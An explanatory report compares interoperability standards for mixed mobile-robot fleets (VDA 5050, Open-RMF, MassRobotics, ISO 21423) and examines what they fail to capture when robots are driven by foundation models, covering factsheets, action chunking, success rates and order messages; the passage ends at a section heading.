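# Interoperability standards for mixed robot fleets and what they leave out when robots run foundation models

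## Mixed robot fleets, their standards and learned robot control

A mixed fleet is a group of mobile robots, of different makers or types, that share a workspace. Hospitals use such robots to carry linen, meals and medicines, while factories and warehouses use them to bring parts to production lines and move pallets. Each maker usually supplies software that assigns work and manages traffic only for its own robots. Interoperability standards give robots and control software from different companies a common set of messages, so that one system can track or direct all the robots in a building. The standards developed around robots that follow rules written by engineers. Some newer robots instead run foundation models, which are large neural networks, trained on broad data, that choose the robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction.

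The standards are meant to prevent robots from different makers from blocking each other, as can happen at a hospital lift. Suppose a linen robot is waiting on the second floor when the lift arrives with another maker's medicine robot inside. Each robot detects an obstacle in the doorway and stops. The linen robot's software has no data showing that the other robot needs to come out, and the medicine robot's software has no way to request two metres of space. Both stay put until a porter pushes one of them aside. Engineers call this a deadlock, meaning that robots block one another and none can move, and here it happens even though both machines work as designed. IFR's *VDA 5050 explained*, an introduction on the site of the International Federation of Robotics, identifies shared lifts and crossing paths as trouble spots. It also mentions a workaround, separate paths for each brand, which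 takes up floor space.

### The layers of a fleet

A delivery starts with a task request, such as a nurse or the hospital's ordering system asking for a linen cart on ward 4. The request specifies an item and a place, but not which robot to use. Fleet control, the central software that assigns work to robots and manages their traffic (older texts say "master control"), picks the robot and the order of jobs. In VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the text of the VDA 5050 standard, fleet control also sends robots to charge, resolves deadlocks and communicates with doors, gates and lifts.

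Navigation software on the robot then locates it on its map and plans a path around obstacles for the next stretch of the journey. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation*, by van Duijkeren, Palmieri and two colleagues at Bosch (2023), divides this job between behaviour planning, which decides matters such as whether to yield at an intersection, and motion planning, which computes a smooth drive within limits on speed and acceleration. The robot's software looks up to about ten seconds ahead, while fleet control considers tasks that will start between half a minute and half an hour later. Below navigation, motor control converts the path into wheel speeds.

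A safety function is a certified protective mechanism that works independently of the task software. Usually, a laser scanner monitors an area around the robot whose size depends on the robot's speed, and a small dedicated computer intervenes when something enters that area. According to van Duijkeren and colleagues, this safety controller overrides any motion command if necessary. At the lift, this mechanism prevents a collision. It also helps cause the deadlock, because it can stop a robot but has no rule for which robot should go first.

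The same Bosch paper describes a typical factory fleet as 50 to 200 robots of four to eight types, often from different vendors, moving at 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second on tasks that take 3 to 20 minutes.

Robots differ in how much of their route they plan themselves. A line-guided robot follows paths fixed in advance, either physical tracks or virtual lines on its map. A freely navigating robot plans its own path between the points it is given, but under VDA's definition it must still follow an exact trajectory if fleet control sends one.

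### VDA 5050, Open-RMF and the MassRobotics standard

VDA 5050 comes from two German industry associations, the VDA for car makers and their suppliers and the VDMA for machine builders. IFL, an institute at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says in *What is the VDA 5050?* that it has led the technical development from the start. Version 3.0 came out in April 2026 after seven years of development, according to the press release from VDA (2026), so work began around 2019. The standard is voluntary and covers factory and warehouse transport in which a single fleet control directs the robots. Robot autonomy was added late. Version 2.1.0, announced in VDA's *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024), let robots steer around obstacles inside a corridor, and version 3.0 is the first to cover the main features of freely navigating robots.

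Open-RMF (Robotics Middleware Framework) is open-source software with shared interfaces, so it is a standard only in a loose sense. Development began in 2018 with funding from Singapore's Ministry of Health, according to the project's *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap*. It was first intended for hospitals, where many kinds of robots move among people and depend on doors and lifts. Airports, malls, hotels and libraries have since piloted or deployed it. A committee of the Open Source Robotics Alliance now manages the project, and its plans include a connection to VDA 5050.

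The MassRobotics standard has a narrower purpose. MassRobotics is a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts. Its working group of robot makers and software companies, including Vecna Robotics, Locus Robotics and InOrbit, published version 1.0 in May 2021 for warehouses and factories. Compliant robots report basic facts such as position, speed and destination. Choi, a sales manager at the robot-navigation company BlueBotics, writes that the standard is for observation only and that a robot should be able to use it alongside VDA 5050.

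The MassRobotics standard would let staff see on one screen that two robots are stuck at the lift. VDA 5050 would let a single fleet control system order one of them away, but only if somebody had written the traffic logic and the connection to the lift, which the standard does not cover. Open-RMF includes software for both.

### Scripted controllers and learned policies

Most robots in these fleets have a scripted controller, which is software that engineers wrote as explicit rules, planners and state machines. A common form is the behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and actions. One branch might make the robot search for a detour inside the permitted area if the way ahead stays blocked for ten seconds, then stop and report if there is none. An engineer can read that branch, test it separately and work out what the robot will do when beds block the corridor.

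A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings, and often an instruction, into robot actions. Developers train it on examples. In the procedure NVIDIA describes for its robot model GR00T N1.7, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers a simulated humanoid through 400 demonstrations of moving an apple onto a plate. A training program then adjusts parts of the network until its output resembles the recorded movements, so no line of code determines when the hand lets go of the apple. The developer measures the policy's success rate in simulation over 100 attempts, or 1,000 for a stronger estimate.

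People accept this loss of legibility because written rules can't cover every situation. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders, explains in a post by the robot-model developer Physical Intelligence (2026) that traditional automation proved too rigid because items, soft packaging and customers' machines vary so much. This is a good argument for learned control in packing, but a weaker one for driving along a corridor, which scripted robots already do well.

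The distinction between scripted and learned control is not always clear. Van Duijkeren and colleagues note that developers can also obtain behaviour trees by machine learning, and a freely navigating robot with a fully scripted planner will change its path when someone leaves a trolley in the way. In practice, the two differ in the evidence available before a robot goes to work. An engineer can both examine a scripted controller's rules and test it, but can only test a learned policy, and the tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try.

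### Where a foundation model can enter

A foundation model can run inside the robot, in an agent layer above the robot's functions, or inside fleet control. Each placement creates different problems for the rest of the fleet.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, runs inside the robot. It is a learned policy, built on a foundation model, that takes images and text and outputs motor commands. It does the work of the navigation software, the arm software or both. Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, includes such a model. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a person asks a humanoid called Apollo 2 to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

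An agent layer is a language model that chooses which robot functions to call and leaves the movement to other software. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 is built for this role. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, describes a model that plans tasks of several steps, calls functions that a developer has defined, and passes motor execution to any vision-language-action (VLA) model. The functions could also be scripted ones, such as "drive to the lift lobby" or "call the lift". The robot would then carry out each drive as predictably as before, but it would be hard to predict which drive the agent layer will choose next.

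A model inside fleet control would assign jobs, set priorities or direct traffic for many robots at once. There are fewer examples of this. Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, reports that Siemens is developing AI agents that schedule factory production. A digital twin, a simulation of the plant, checks each schedule before release. Production scheduling is one level above directing robot traffic. Parada also presents several robots of different types working together under Gemini Robotics ER 2, but coordinating a small team tidying a room is much easier than coordinating a hundred vehicles in a factory's driving lanes. If a model did run fleet control, a bad decision would reach the whole fleet even if every robot had a scripted controller and every message were correctly formed.

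### How a VLA acts in bursts

A large network is too slow to compute each motor command separately. These robots take 20 to 50 commands a second, but one pass through even a fairly small VLA, with three billion parameters, takes roughly a tenth of a second. The model therefore uses the current camera images to produce a short sequence of future actions at once, called an "action chunk". The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, and the model then produces another from new images.

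*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) writes this as a probability distribution, π(a | o, C), over the next H actions a, given recent observations o (camera images and joint positions) and a prompt C. The robot executes only the first k of these actions. At f commands a second, k/f seconds pass between one set of images and the next.

The numbers vary a good deal between models and between users of the same model. The Gemini figures in the table come from *CLIFT* (2026), in which Chen, Srikanth and colleagues trained Google DeepMind's smaller on-robot VLA for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The default for GR00T N1.7 appears in *The Robot Data Factory* (2026). *HAF-VLA* (2026) used its own settings for π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model included for comparison.

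| Model and robot | Length of a chunk | Executed before the next chunk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, most robots (50 commands a second) | 50 actions, 1 s | 15 or 25 actions, 0.3 or 0.5 s | Ai and colleagues |
| π0.7, UR5e industrial arms (20 a second) | 50 actions, 2.5 s | 15 or 25 actions, 0.75 or 1.25 s | Ai and colleagues |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device, Unitree G1 humanoid | 1.6 s | the whole chunk | Chen and colleagues |
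| GR00T N1.7, default setting | set by the developer | 16 actions | *The Robot Data Factory* |
| π0.5, humanoid | 100 actions | 40 actions | *HAF-VLA* |

Computing time makes the images even older. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) gives an example delay of 139 milliseconds for a mobile robot that sends its images to a separate computer, and the company trained π0.7 for delays of up to 240 milliseconds. With that maximum delay and 25 actions at 50 a second, the last action before a new chunk takes over is based on images 0.74 seconds old. A factory robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 1.1 metres in that time, and 2.4 metres during the Gemini humanoid's 1.6-second chunk. The models in the table mostly move arms, at lower speeds, and any safety scanner keeps working between chunks, but these distances are large enough to matter in a doorway.

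The bigger difficulty for fleet control is predicting where the robot will go after the current action chunk. A scripted navigator also plans in detail only seconds ahead, but it follows a route on a map and can send that route to other software. π0.7 has a written subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and, in some configurations, a generated image of how the scene should look shortly afterwards, which a second model renews at least every four seconds. Neither the subtask nor the image contains a position and a time that fleet control could use to keep another robot clear.

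Successive chunks can also conflict. Physical Intelligence explains that a new chunk may differ from the last because the model is reacting to new information or because it has sampled another of the strategies it learned. The company's earlier robots paused between chunks to avoid the resulting jerks. Its later method, real-time chunking, keeps the actions the robot will carry out while the next chunk is being computed and has the model fill in the rest to match. In tests on six tasks, the robots' rate of work did not fall even with 200 milliseconds of extra delay. The method makes movement smooth from one chunk to the next, but it does not ensure that a robot which passed a parked bed on the left today will do so tomorrow.

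### Learned policies at work in late 2026

VLAs are now used outside the laboratory, mostly for jobs where the robot stays in one place. Physical Intelligence's partner Weave has robots folding customers' laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's robots pack orders in warehouses across the United States. Both used the model π0.6. One of Ultra's robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with remote staff stepping in when the model failed. If that percentage measures time, as Weave's does, an eight-hour shift would include about 17 minutes of human control. The industry news site HumanoidMegaHub reported on 5 December 2026 that a 62-billion-parameter robot model from Amazon already runs on 500 robots.

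Robot makers can now get foundation models without building them. NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7 in April with open weights and a licence for commercial use, and says LG Electronics, AGIBOT and NEURA Robotics are among the firms adopting its GR00T models for industrial humanoids. Since October 2026, outside developers have been able to adapt Physical Intelligence's latest models through a test programme and run them from the cloud, which puts a network connection between a robot's cameras and its next movement. Google DeepMind is more restrictive and offers its newest on-robot vision-language-action model only to a select group of testers (*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

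How well these models work depends heavily on how familiar the job is. Chen and colleagues brought their humanoid close to 100% success on tabletop tasks after two hours of demonstrations per task and two rounds of practice on the real robot. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the humanoid maker Figure reached a 56% success rate in 30 homes its robots had never been in, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a similar gap within a single task. The robot had no specific training on air fryers. When told only to load a sweet potato into one, it did part of the job after a few false starts, and it did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching. A success rate from one building is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot will work in another.

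More robots with learned policies may soon work alongside conventional fleets. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### The assumptions behind the standards

All three standards rely on robots reporting facts about themselves, and the reports are useful only if the robots then behave accordingly. A VDA 5050 robot lists its size, limits and functions in a message called the factsheet, and it completes the released part of its route even if the network connection fails. Open-RMF compares robots' planned positions and times. MassRobotics messages include a destination. When a scripted controller produces such a report, an engineer can trace it to the code that will also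 move the robot.

The standards may rest on several assumptions about robot behaviour that a learned policy could break. Fleet control depends on a fixed list of what each robot can do, and on the same order leading to much the same movement each time. The robot's software must settle its route early enough to share it, and must detect and report its own failures. The operator assumes that the deployed robot still behaves like the one they approved.

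If a VLA drives the robot, all of these become uncertain. If an agent layer sits above scripted functions, the driving is unaffected, but the sequence of jobs becomes uncertain. If the model is inside fleet control, the robots' reports are as trustworthy as before, but the orders they receive become uncertain. Some reports, such as battery level or a stop triggered by the safety scanner, should remain reliable in every case because they come from components that the model does not replace.

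## Choosing a standard and declaring what each robot can do

The choice of standard depends mostly on what the shared software has to do. MassRobotics messages are enough for a supervisor who only wants to see every robot on one map. A factory that wants one program to assign jobs to every robot needs VDA 5050 and robot makers willing to let another company's software command their robots. A hospital that already owns two makers' fleet managers may prefer to keep both and add Open-RMF to decide which robot gets the lift.

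A site can also combine standards. At a trade conference in 2022, Florian Pestoni, head of the fleet-software company InOrbit, said he expected many companies to implement more than one (Demaitre and Contreras, *MassRobotics Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week*). Since October 2026, buyers have also been able to choose ISO 21423, from the International Organization for Standardization.

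| Standard | What it lets one party do | Who decides where robots go | Lifts and doors | Intended setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MassRobotics 1.0 | See each robot's position, state and destination | Each maker's own software | Not covered | Warehouses and factories |
| VDA 5050 3.0 | Send a robot a route and a list of actions | One fleet control | A job for fleet control, with no standard message | Material transport in factories and warehouses |
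| Open-RMF | Coordinate the plans of separate fleets | Each maker's software, after a check for conflicts | Included | Hospitals first, later airports, malls and hotels |
| ISO 21423 | Exchange status and task availability among robots, fleet managers and other equipment | Outside the standard | Included | Industrial workplaces closed to the public |

### The MassRobotics messages

Pressure from a customer started the MassRobotics work. In 2019 Aaron Prather, then a technology adviser at FedEx Express, warned robot vendors that large users would look elsewhere if their robots could not work together. Vendors, engineers and users formed a working group the next year and consulted FedEx, Procter & Gamble and DHL. MassRobotics reports that these companies were already testing robots from several suppliers and that no single supplier could do every task they needed. Some wanted interoperability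 immediately, while others wanted it within 18 to 24 months.

The group ranked the possible work by difficulty. Sharing robots' locations looked easiest, assigning tasks across brands harder, and sharing chargers or bringing in robot arms harder still. Members agreed to do only the easiest part first, since every vendor could adopt a simple standard cheaply. Some also doubted that a fleet needed to reveal each robot's capabilities outside its own network. Version 1.0 therefore has no way to send a robot an instruction.

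Each robot sends two kinds of message. The setup message gives the maker's name, the model, the dimensions and a unique identifier. The status message changes as the robot works. It includes a timestamp, the robot's position, speed, direction and destination, and whether the robot is active or idle, available or unavailable. MassRobotics explains in its public code repository that workers can report similar information from mobile devices, which would put a picker on foot on the same map as the forklifts.

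Vendors do not have to share their maps, so a report that a robot is at (12, 4) is useless to another company's software until both companies agree on where (0, 0) is and which way the axes point. The working group considered using GPS and fixed reference points to align the coordinates. At the 2022 conference, robots from MiR and Locus Robotics kept different internal maps, and InOrbit drew the shared map in PowerPoint. Jason Walker of Locus said that the three companies had set up the demonstration in about 20 minutes. That figure excludes most of the work, because they had already built the standard into their products.

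The group compared about nine transport options and shortlisted MQTT, which passes every message through a central program called a broker, and WebSockets, which keep a direct connection open between two programs. It chose WebSockets after considering factors such as security, firewalls and dependence on outside software. The messages are in JSON, a text format made of named values. VDA 5050 also uses JSON but sends it over MQTT, so a robot that supports both standards needs both kinds of connection. Supporting both is a fairly small job. InOrbit's *New package to bridge ROS2 with Mass AMR Interoperability Standard* describes free software that fills in the MassRobotics fields from a robot's internal data according to a settings file.

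There is little evidence of use in real buildings. FedEx hosted the first public demonstration in 2021 at its laboratory in Memphis, where a shared map showed equipment from Vecna Robotics, Waypoint Robotics and the wireless-charging company WiBotic. When an engineer asked about real deployments the following year, Tom Ryden, the executive director of MassRobotics, said there were some but no large ones. The demonstrations show that different vendors can put their robots on one map, but none tested whether the map helped anyone prevent a blockage.

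### Version 2 and the ISO standard

Version 2 was supposed to add standards for communicating missions and for automatic charging, which MassRobotics (2022) listed as the next steps in slides from May 2022. The mission standard came out of a research project led by Siemens and FedEx and was meant to keep too many robots from choosing the same efficient route at once. Status messages cannot prevent this because each robot's software may pick the route before the messages show other robots arriving there.

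Logistics Viewpoints' *MassRobotics AMR Interoperability* describes the proposed design's "InterOp Facilitator" as a program that would connect to every robot or fleet manager and pass messages among them. A list would define the missions that they readily supported, so a delivery fleet could have sent a forklift fleet a request in terms both could process. Without the facilitator, each fleet would need its own connection to every other one.

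The facilitator seems never to have reached a published standard, but two later efforts took up parts of the plan. One is a working group that wants robots to announce what they are trying to do. Its leaders are Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard, and Andrew Singletary, head of the robot-safety company 3Laws. TechNewsWorld's *Robotics Framework Aims to Prevent Conflicts in Shared Spaces* gives the example of a robot with an arm that is working at a bench in a pharmaceutical plant when another robot needs to pass. The second robot announces its intended path, and the first replies that it will move soon or stay, so the second can wait or choose another way.

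Singletary's group must choose a vocabulary of tasks that is short enough for vendors to implement without difficulty but long enough to cover all the robots. The group intends to include humanoids, many of which will run learned policies. Such a policy may already have a written subtask that the robot could announce, but the reply in the example also requires an estimate of how long the robot will stay. A VLA does not produce that estimate unless its developers add this capability.

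The other effort was ISO 21423. ISO was beginning to adopt version 1.0 of the MassRobotics standard in 2022, according to Demaitre and Contreras. *Robotics*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, dates the formal start to July 2023, the draft to July 2025 and the final draft to May 2026. ISO (2026) published the standard on 14 October. It covers more than the MassRobotics standard, setting communication requirements for fleet managers, lifts, automatic doors, alarm systems and business software as well as robots.

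A hospital should check the scope of ISO 21423 before putting the standard in a tender. The standard excludes medical applications and defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the people are working-age adults and members of the public are not reasonably expected. A ward corridor with visitors and children doesn't meet that definition. A staff-only supply tunnel might be within the scope, depending on what counts as "medical". The standard also contains no safety or navigation requirements.

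The engineer Andrew O'Shei doubts that the common messages will settle much by themselves, because coordination also needs rules about which robot yields (*ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets*, 2026). He also argues that vendors could adopt the standard only to export data while keeping traffic management closed. This seems right, given what happened with MassRobotics 1.0. It is also too early to know how many vendors will adopt the standard. The announcement apparently mentioned neither a certification scheme nor a timetable for adoption, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade report.

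Companies that buy or sell robots in China also have the national standard GB/T 47864-2026 to consider. It sets requirements for the data interfaces of systems that dispatch industrial mobile robots and takes effect on 1 February 2027, according to 中华网's *推动机器人调度接口国标落地！优艾智合以标准定义协同范式* (2026).

### What VDA 5050 leaves to the site

VDA 5050 gives the shared software much more power than the MassRobotics standard does, yet its scope is also narrow. In version 3.0.0, VDA lists six subjects that the document does not address:

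- **Safety requirements.** Nobody should apply the document as a safety standard. Separate standards, such as ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks, cover that.
- **Traffic management logic.** There are no methods for routing, priority, congestion or deadlock, so two fleet-control products can send correct messages to the same robots and produce very different traffic.
- **Other communication interfaces.** The messages run between fleet control and robots. A lift, a door or a warehouse database needs its own connection.
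- **Project coordination and implementation.** This includes commissioning, validation and acceptance tests.
- **Operational responsibilities.** VDA does not divide duties among the operator, the integrator who installs the system, the robot maker and the fleet-control supplier.
- **Cybersecurity measures.** Whoever configures the message broker has to secure it. VDA warns in passing that a robot cannot verify who sent it an immediate command.

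VDA still assigns some of this work to fleet control, including deadlocks and lifts, without specifying how to do it.

There are good reasons to stop there. ISO already has a safety standard for driverless trucks, and a second set of rules could contradict it. A car plant with one-way aisles needs different traffic logic from a warehouse where robots roam freely, and VDA wants an interface that works in any industry. Fleet control suppliers also compete on their traffic logic, so they would have little reason to share it. Liability is probably another reason, since VDA and VDMA disclaim it at the front of the document and make the user responsible for correct use. The MassRobotics group's argument about cheap adoption also applies here.

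This adds installation work for the site. VDA expects people to configure the robots and fleet control by hand at the start, and again whenever the system changes. They have to define the routes, loading stations, chargers and waiting places. Fleet control can import the routes through a separate VDMA file format, the Layout Interchange Format, but people still have to draw them and decide which are one-way. A lift connection costs about the same for six robots as for sixty, so a small site pays more per robot.

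Failing to divide responsibilities can be harder to fix afterwards. Suppose a forklift and a delivery robot block each other for an hour and production stops. Each robot followed its order, and fleet control sent both orders in the correct format, so each supplier can show that it complied with VDA 5050. Unless the contract made one of them responsible for traffic, the operator will have trouble recovering the cost.

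### A choice for six robots

A parts warehouse beside a factory might have three forklifts from one maker, two small delivery robots from another and a cleaning robot from a third. The delivery robots cross the forklift aisle on their way to the production line, and they take a lift to a workshop upstairs.

A standard helps this warehouse because the next forklift it buys can use an existing message format. Standards are also often recommended because they reduce the number of connections, but they do so only when there are more than three makers. Connecting *n* makers' systems directly to one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, while connecting each to a shared system takes *n*. For this warehouse's three makers, both numbers are 3. For six makers, they are 15 and 6.

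The manager should first look for places where one robot has to wait for another. Here the delivery robots cross the forklifts' path all day. If the site only showed MassRobotics status messages on one screen, a supervisor would have to walk over to clear each blockage. Those messages might be enough if the fleets had separate aisles and the cleaner ran at night, and staff could step in when robots occasionally got in each other's way.

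The choice then depends on whether the makers let their robots take orders from someone else's software. If the forklifts and delivery robots both support VDA 5050, one fleet control can send all five their routes and decide which crosses first. They should also support the same major version. VDA raises the first number of the version when a change breaks compatibility, for example by adding a required field, so fleet control written for 3.0 may fail with a forklift that supports only 2.1. The warehouse may not have to buy fleet control. InOrbit released open-source software for this in September 2026, and AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026) describes it as standard-compliant, though the manager would still need to ask which standard and which version.

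The cleaner fits the VDA standard badly because the standard defines a mobile robot as a driverless system for material transport. The cleaner's maker could still implement the messages and define a "clean" action, but it would be easier to run the cleaner after the last delivery. If it has to work during the day, it could report its position through MassRobotics messages while fleet control keeps the other robots out of its aisle, but someone would have to program the connection between those messages and fleet control.

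If the delivery robots' maker insists on its own fleet manager, VDA 5050 will not work for them, and Open-RMF becomes the better choice. The warehouse would then need a fleet adapter for each maker, a program that translates between that maker's robots and the shared system. Theobald has objected that Open-RMF is "more of an implementation than a standard", built for a hospital in Singapore, and that another company could not simply adopt it. He was promoting a different standard, and Open-RMF has since been used in other kinds of building, but he is right that adopting it takes work. Its traffic messages may also change, since in August 2025 the project's Interoperability Special Interest Group (2025) was discussing new ones that would suit both robots on fixed paths and robots that move freely.

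The best option for this warehouse is probably to use VDA 5050 for five robots and schedule the cleaner for the night shift, provided the fleet-control supplier already has a working connection to that model of lift. If it doesn't, the saving over Open-RMF could disappear.

A site should write access to the robots' data into the purchase contract, whichever standard it chooses. Singapore's Changi General Hospital did this for RoMi-H, its system for coordinating robots. The hospital's *RoMi-H CHART Framework* requires vendors to supply each robot's travel path, location, battery level and fault reports. It also grades how well a robot can exchange information and commands with the system, and requires a grade of at least "Medium".

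### The factsheet

A robot advertised as supporting VDA 5050 may support only part of it. The standard requires every robot to support only three of its predefined actions, which pause the robot, resume its work and cancel its order. Many other features are optional, and vendors often add support in stages. Seegrid, an American forklift maker and member of the MassRobotics group, was rolling out only basic VDA 5050 functions in July 2025 and expected full compliance in 2026 (Edwards, 2025, *Seegrid supports VDA5050 to enable interoperability for modern industrial automation environments*). A buyer can check a robot's factsheet, preferably before signing a contract, to see what it supports.

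The factsheet is a mandatory message that a robot sends to help people set it up in fleet control, and fleet control can request it again at any time. It begins with the robot's class. The suggested classes are forklift, conveyor, tugger and carrier, and makers may add their own. Other fields give the drive system, the heaviest load the robot can carry and how it finds its position, such as by laser reflectors or natural landmarks. The factsheet also shows whether the robot follows fixed lines or plans its own path, and which of ten kinds of zone it supports. A zone is an area of the map with a rule attached, such as a speed limit. If the delivery robots support speed-limit zones and the forklifts do not, fleet control must slow the forklifts some other way.

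The physical limits are numbers that software can use directly, including the robot's length, width and height, its minimum and maximum speeds, and its maximum acceleration and deceleration with a full load. From a speed *v* and a deceleration *a*, fleet control can estimate a stopping distance of *v*²/2*a*. A forklift that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs at least 4 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act. The factsheet can also contain outlines of the robot with and without its load.

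A separate section covers loads. For each load type, such as a standard European pallet, the maker can state the dimensions, the maximum weight and the range of heights at which the robot may handle it. The maker can also give a lower speed limit for carrying that load and the approximate time needed to pick it up. One type can appear several times, so a forklift's maker could declare a higher weight limit for low shelves than for high ones.

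The list of actions comes next. Each entry gives the action's name, the parameters it accepts, and whether fleet control may pause or cancel it. The maker describes the action and its result in free text. A final section records software and hardware versions as key-value pairs, for example "softwareVersion" and "v1.12.4-beta". VDA does not prescribe which keys to use.

Fleet control has to accept all this without checking it, but that is rarely a serious problem for a conventional robot. An engineer can measure the robot's width, time a pickup and weigh a test load. The operator also enters the robot's physical properties in fleet control, so a wrong number in either place may show up as a mismatch.

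### Describing a learned "pick" skill

Suppose one of the delivery robots gets an arm and a learned policy that takes mixed items from open shelves. Roughly this arrangement already exists commercially. Youibot, a Chinese company that helped write the new GB/T standard, says its system breaks long jobs into small tasks, which a VLA on each robot controls, according to 中华网.

VDA 5050 has a predefined action called "pick", and it suits the new robot reasonably well. Fleet control can specify the station, the type of load, its identifier and its height, all of them optional. The robot reports that the action is finished once the load is on board. If the attempt fails, the robot can report that the failure is final, or that it could try again and is waiting for instructions. Part of its factsheet might look like this:

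```json
"mobileRobotActions": [{
  "actionType": "pick",
  "actionDescription": "Takes boxes and bags from open shelves",
  "actionScopes": ["NODE"],
  "actionResult": "Item is in the tray",
  "blockingTypes": ["HARD"],
  "pauseAllowed": true,
  "cancelAllowed": true
}],
"mobileRobotConfiguration": {
  "versions": [
    {"key": "softwareVersion", "value": "4.2.0"},
    {"key": "pickPolicyVersion", "value": "2026-11-18"}
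  ]
}
```

The fields follow the standard, but a robot with a scripted gripper could send almost the same message. The maker invented the key "pickPolicyVersion", so engineers at another company have no reason to make their fleet control software read it. The table shows where the maker could put the rest of the information that might be useful to a planner.

| Information | Nearest place in the factsheet | What is missing |
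|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Free-text description of the action | A number that software can read, with the number of trials |
| Conditions in which the skill works | Load type, size, weight, height, depth and tilt | Lighting, clutter, wrapping and similar conditions, except as free text |
| Training data | Free text, or an invented version key | An agreed way to identify the data |
| Policy version | An invented version key | An agreed key, and a link between that key and the "pick" action |

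Scripted picks have no success-rate field either. This matters little when a forklift lifts a standard pallet from a known height, because the load section already describes most of the relevant conditions. But the learned skill is useful because the items vary, and a planner can't tell from a list of sizes and weights that the arm has trouble with clear plastic bags.

A success rate would need to be sent with the number of trials and the test conditions. If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 89% to 98%. Over a shift of 200 picks, that means about 4 to 22 failures, and the difference could determine whether the warehouse needs a person standing by. With 950 successes in 1,000 trials, the range narrows to between 8 and 13 failures. Both calculations assume that the warehouse's shelves and items resemble those in the test.

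There is a fair case against putting advertised success rates in messages between machines, because makers would choose flattering tests and the site has to run its own acceptance trials anyway, which VDA deliberately leaves out of the standard. But fleet control still needs some idea of reliability during the shift. When a pick fails and the robot can try again, fleet control has to choose between another attempt and sending for a person. If each attempt takes 30 seconds and has an 80% chance of success, a pick takes 37.5 seconds on average, including retries. But if the policy has just failed on a clear plastic bag, its chance on the second attempt may be close to zero. The factsheet gives a single approximate pickup time, which covers neither case.

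The action list is a bigger problem for a robot that accepts written instructions, because it may not show what the robot can do. VDA lets makers define new actions when none of the standard ones fits, and a parameter can be any string of text. A maker could therefore declare a single action called "performTask" with a parameter called "instruction", and the factsheet would be valid. Fleet control could send "put the blue crate by the door" or "change the ceiling light" in the same correct format, but the list would not show which of the two the robot can do. An agent layer that calls scripted functions is easier to describe, because each function can keep its ordinary entry even if a language model determines when it runs.

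Of the four missing items, the policy version would be the easiest to add and probably the most useful. The site could require the robot's supplier to report the version under an agreed key, and require the fleet-control supplier to withhold "pick" orders whenever that version is not on the site's approved list. This would take a paragraph in each contract and a little programming, with no change to VDA 5050. The check works only if the robot's supplier changes the version every time it retrains the policy, even when the rest of the software stays the same.

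## Sending orders and granting permission to move

Once fleet control has the factsheets, it can send orders. An order sets the stretch of route a robot may use. Version 3.0 leaves more planning to freely navigating robots, so it adds ways for them to request permission and share their plans. Many web pages still describe version 2, which had neither zones nor shared paths.

### The message channels

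Fleet control and the robots communicate through the MQTT broker. Each message goes to a named channel, called a topic, and the broker forwards it to every program subscribed to that topic. VDA defines eight topics.

| Topic | Sender | Content | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| order | Fleet control | Routes, and actions to perform along them | Yes |
| instantActions | Fleet control | Commands for immediate execution, such as pause or cancel | Yes |
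| responses | Fleet control | Answers to robots' requests | No |
| zoneSet | Fleet control | Areas of the map with rules attached | No |
| state | Robot | Position, progress, load, battery, errors and requests | Yes |
| visualization | Robot | Frequent updates of position and planned path | No |
| connection | Robot or broker | Whether the robot is online | Yes |
| factsheet | Robot | Size, limits and supported functions | Yes |

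A full topic name usually includes the major version, the maker and the robot's serial number, as in `vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order`. A robot sends a state message at least every 30 seconds and whenever something relevant changes, such as when it passes a point on its route or picks up a load.

All topics except "connection" use MQTT's best-effort setting, so the sender transmits each message once and gets no confirmation of delivery. Some messages will be lost on a factory's wireless network, and many of the rules for orders exist because of this.

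### An order as a chain of nodes and edges

An order describes a route as a chain of nodes, which are points on the map, and edges, which connect them. Fleet control holds the whole road network and sends each robot only the part it needs. If forklifts are not allowed to use a certain edge, fleet control leaves that edge out of their orders and sends them no data about the restriction.

A node can specify a position, a heading and how close the robot has to come before the node counts as passed. An edge can set a maximum speed and a maximum height, and can include the exact curve that a line-guided robot must follow. Both can carry actions, such as "pick" at a node beside a shelf. Each floor has its own map, so a robot that takes a lift switches to the new floor's map and continues from the matching lift node.

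Every node and edge also has a true-or-false field called "released". The robot should drive the released part of the route, called the base. The rest is the horizon, which fleet control currently plans but has not yet approved. The last node of the base is the decision point, where the robot must stop unless it has received an extension to the base by then. Fleet control can release an edge only if it also releases the nodes at both ends, and it cannot release anything beyond an unreleased edge.

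### Extending the route

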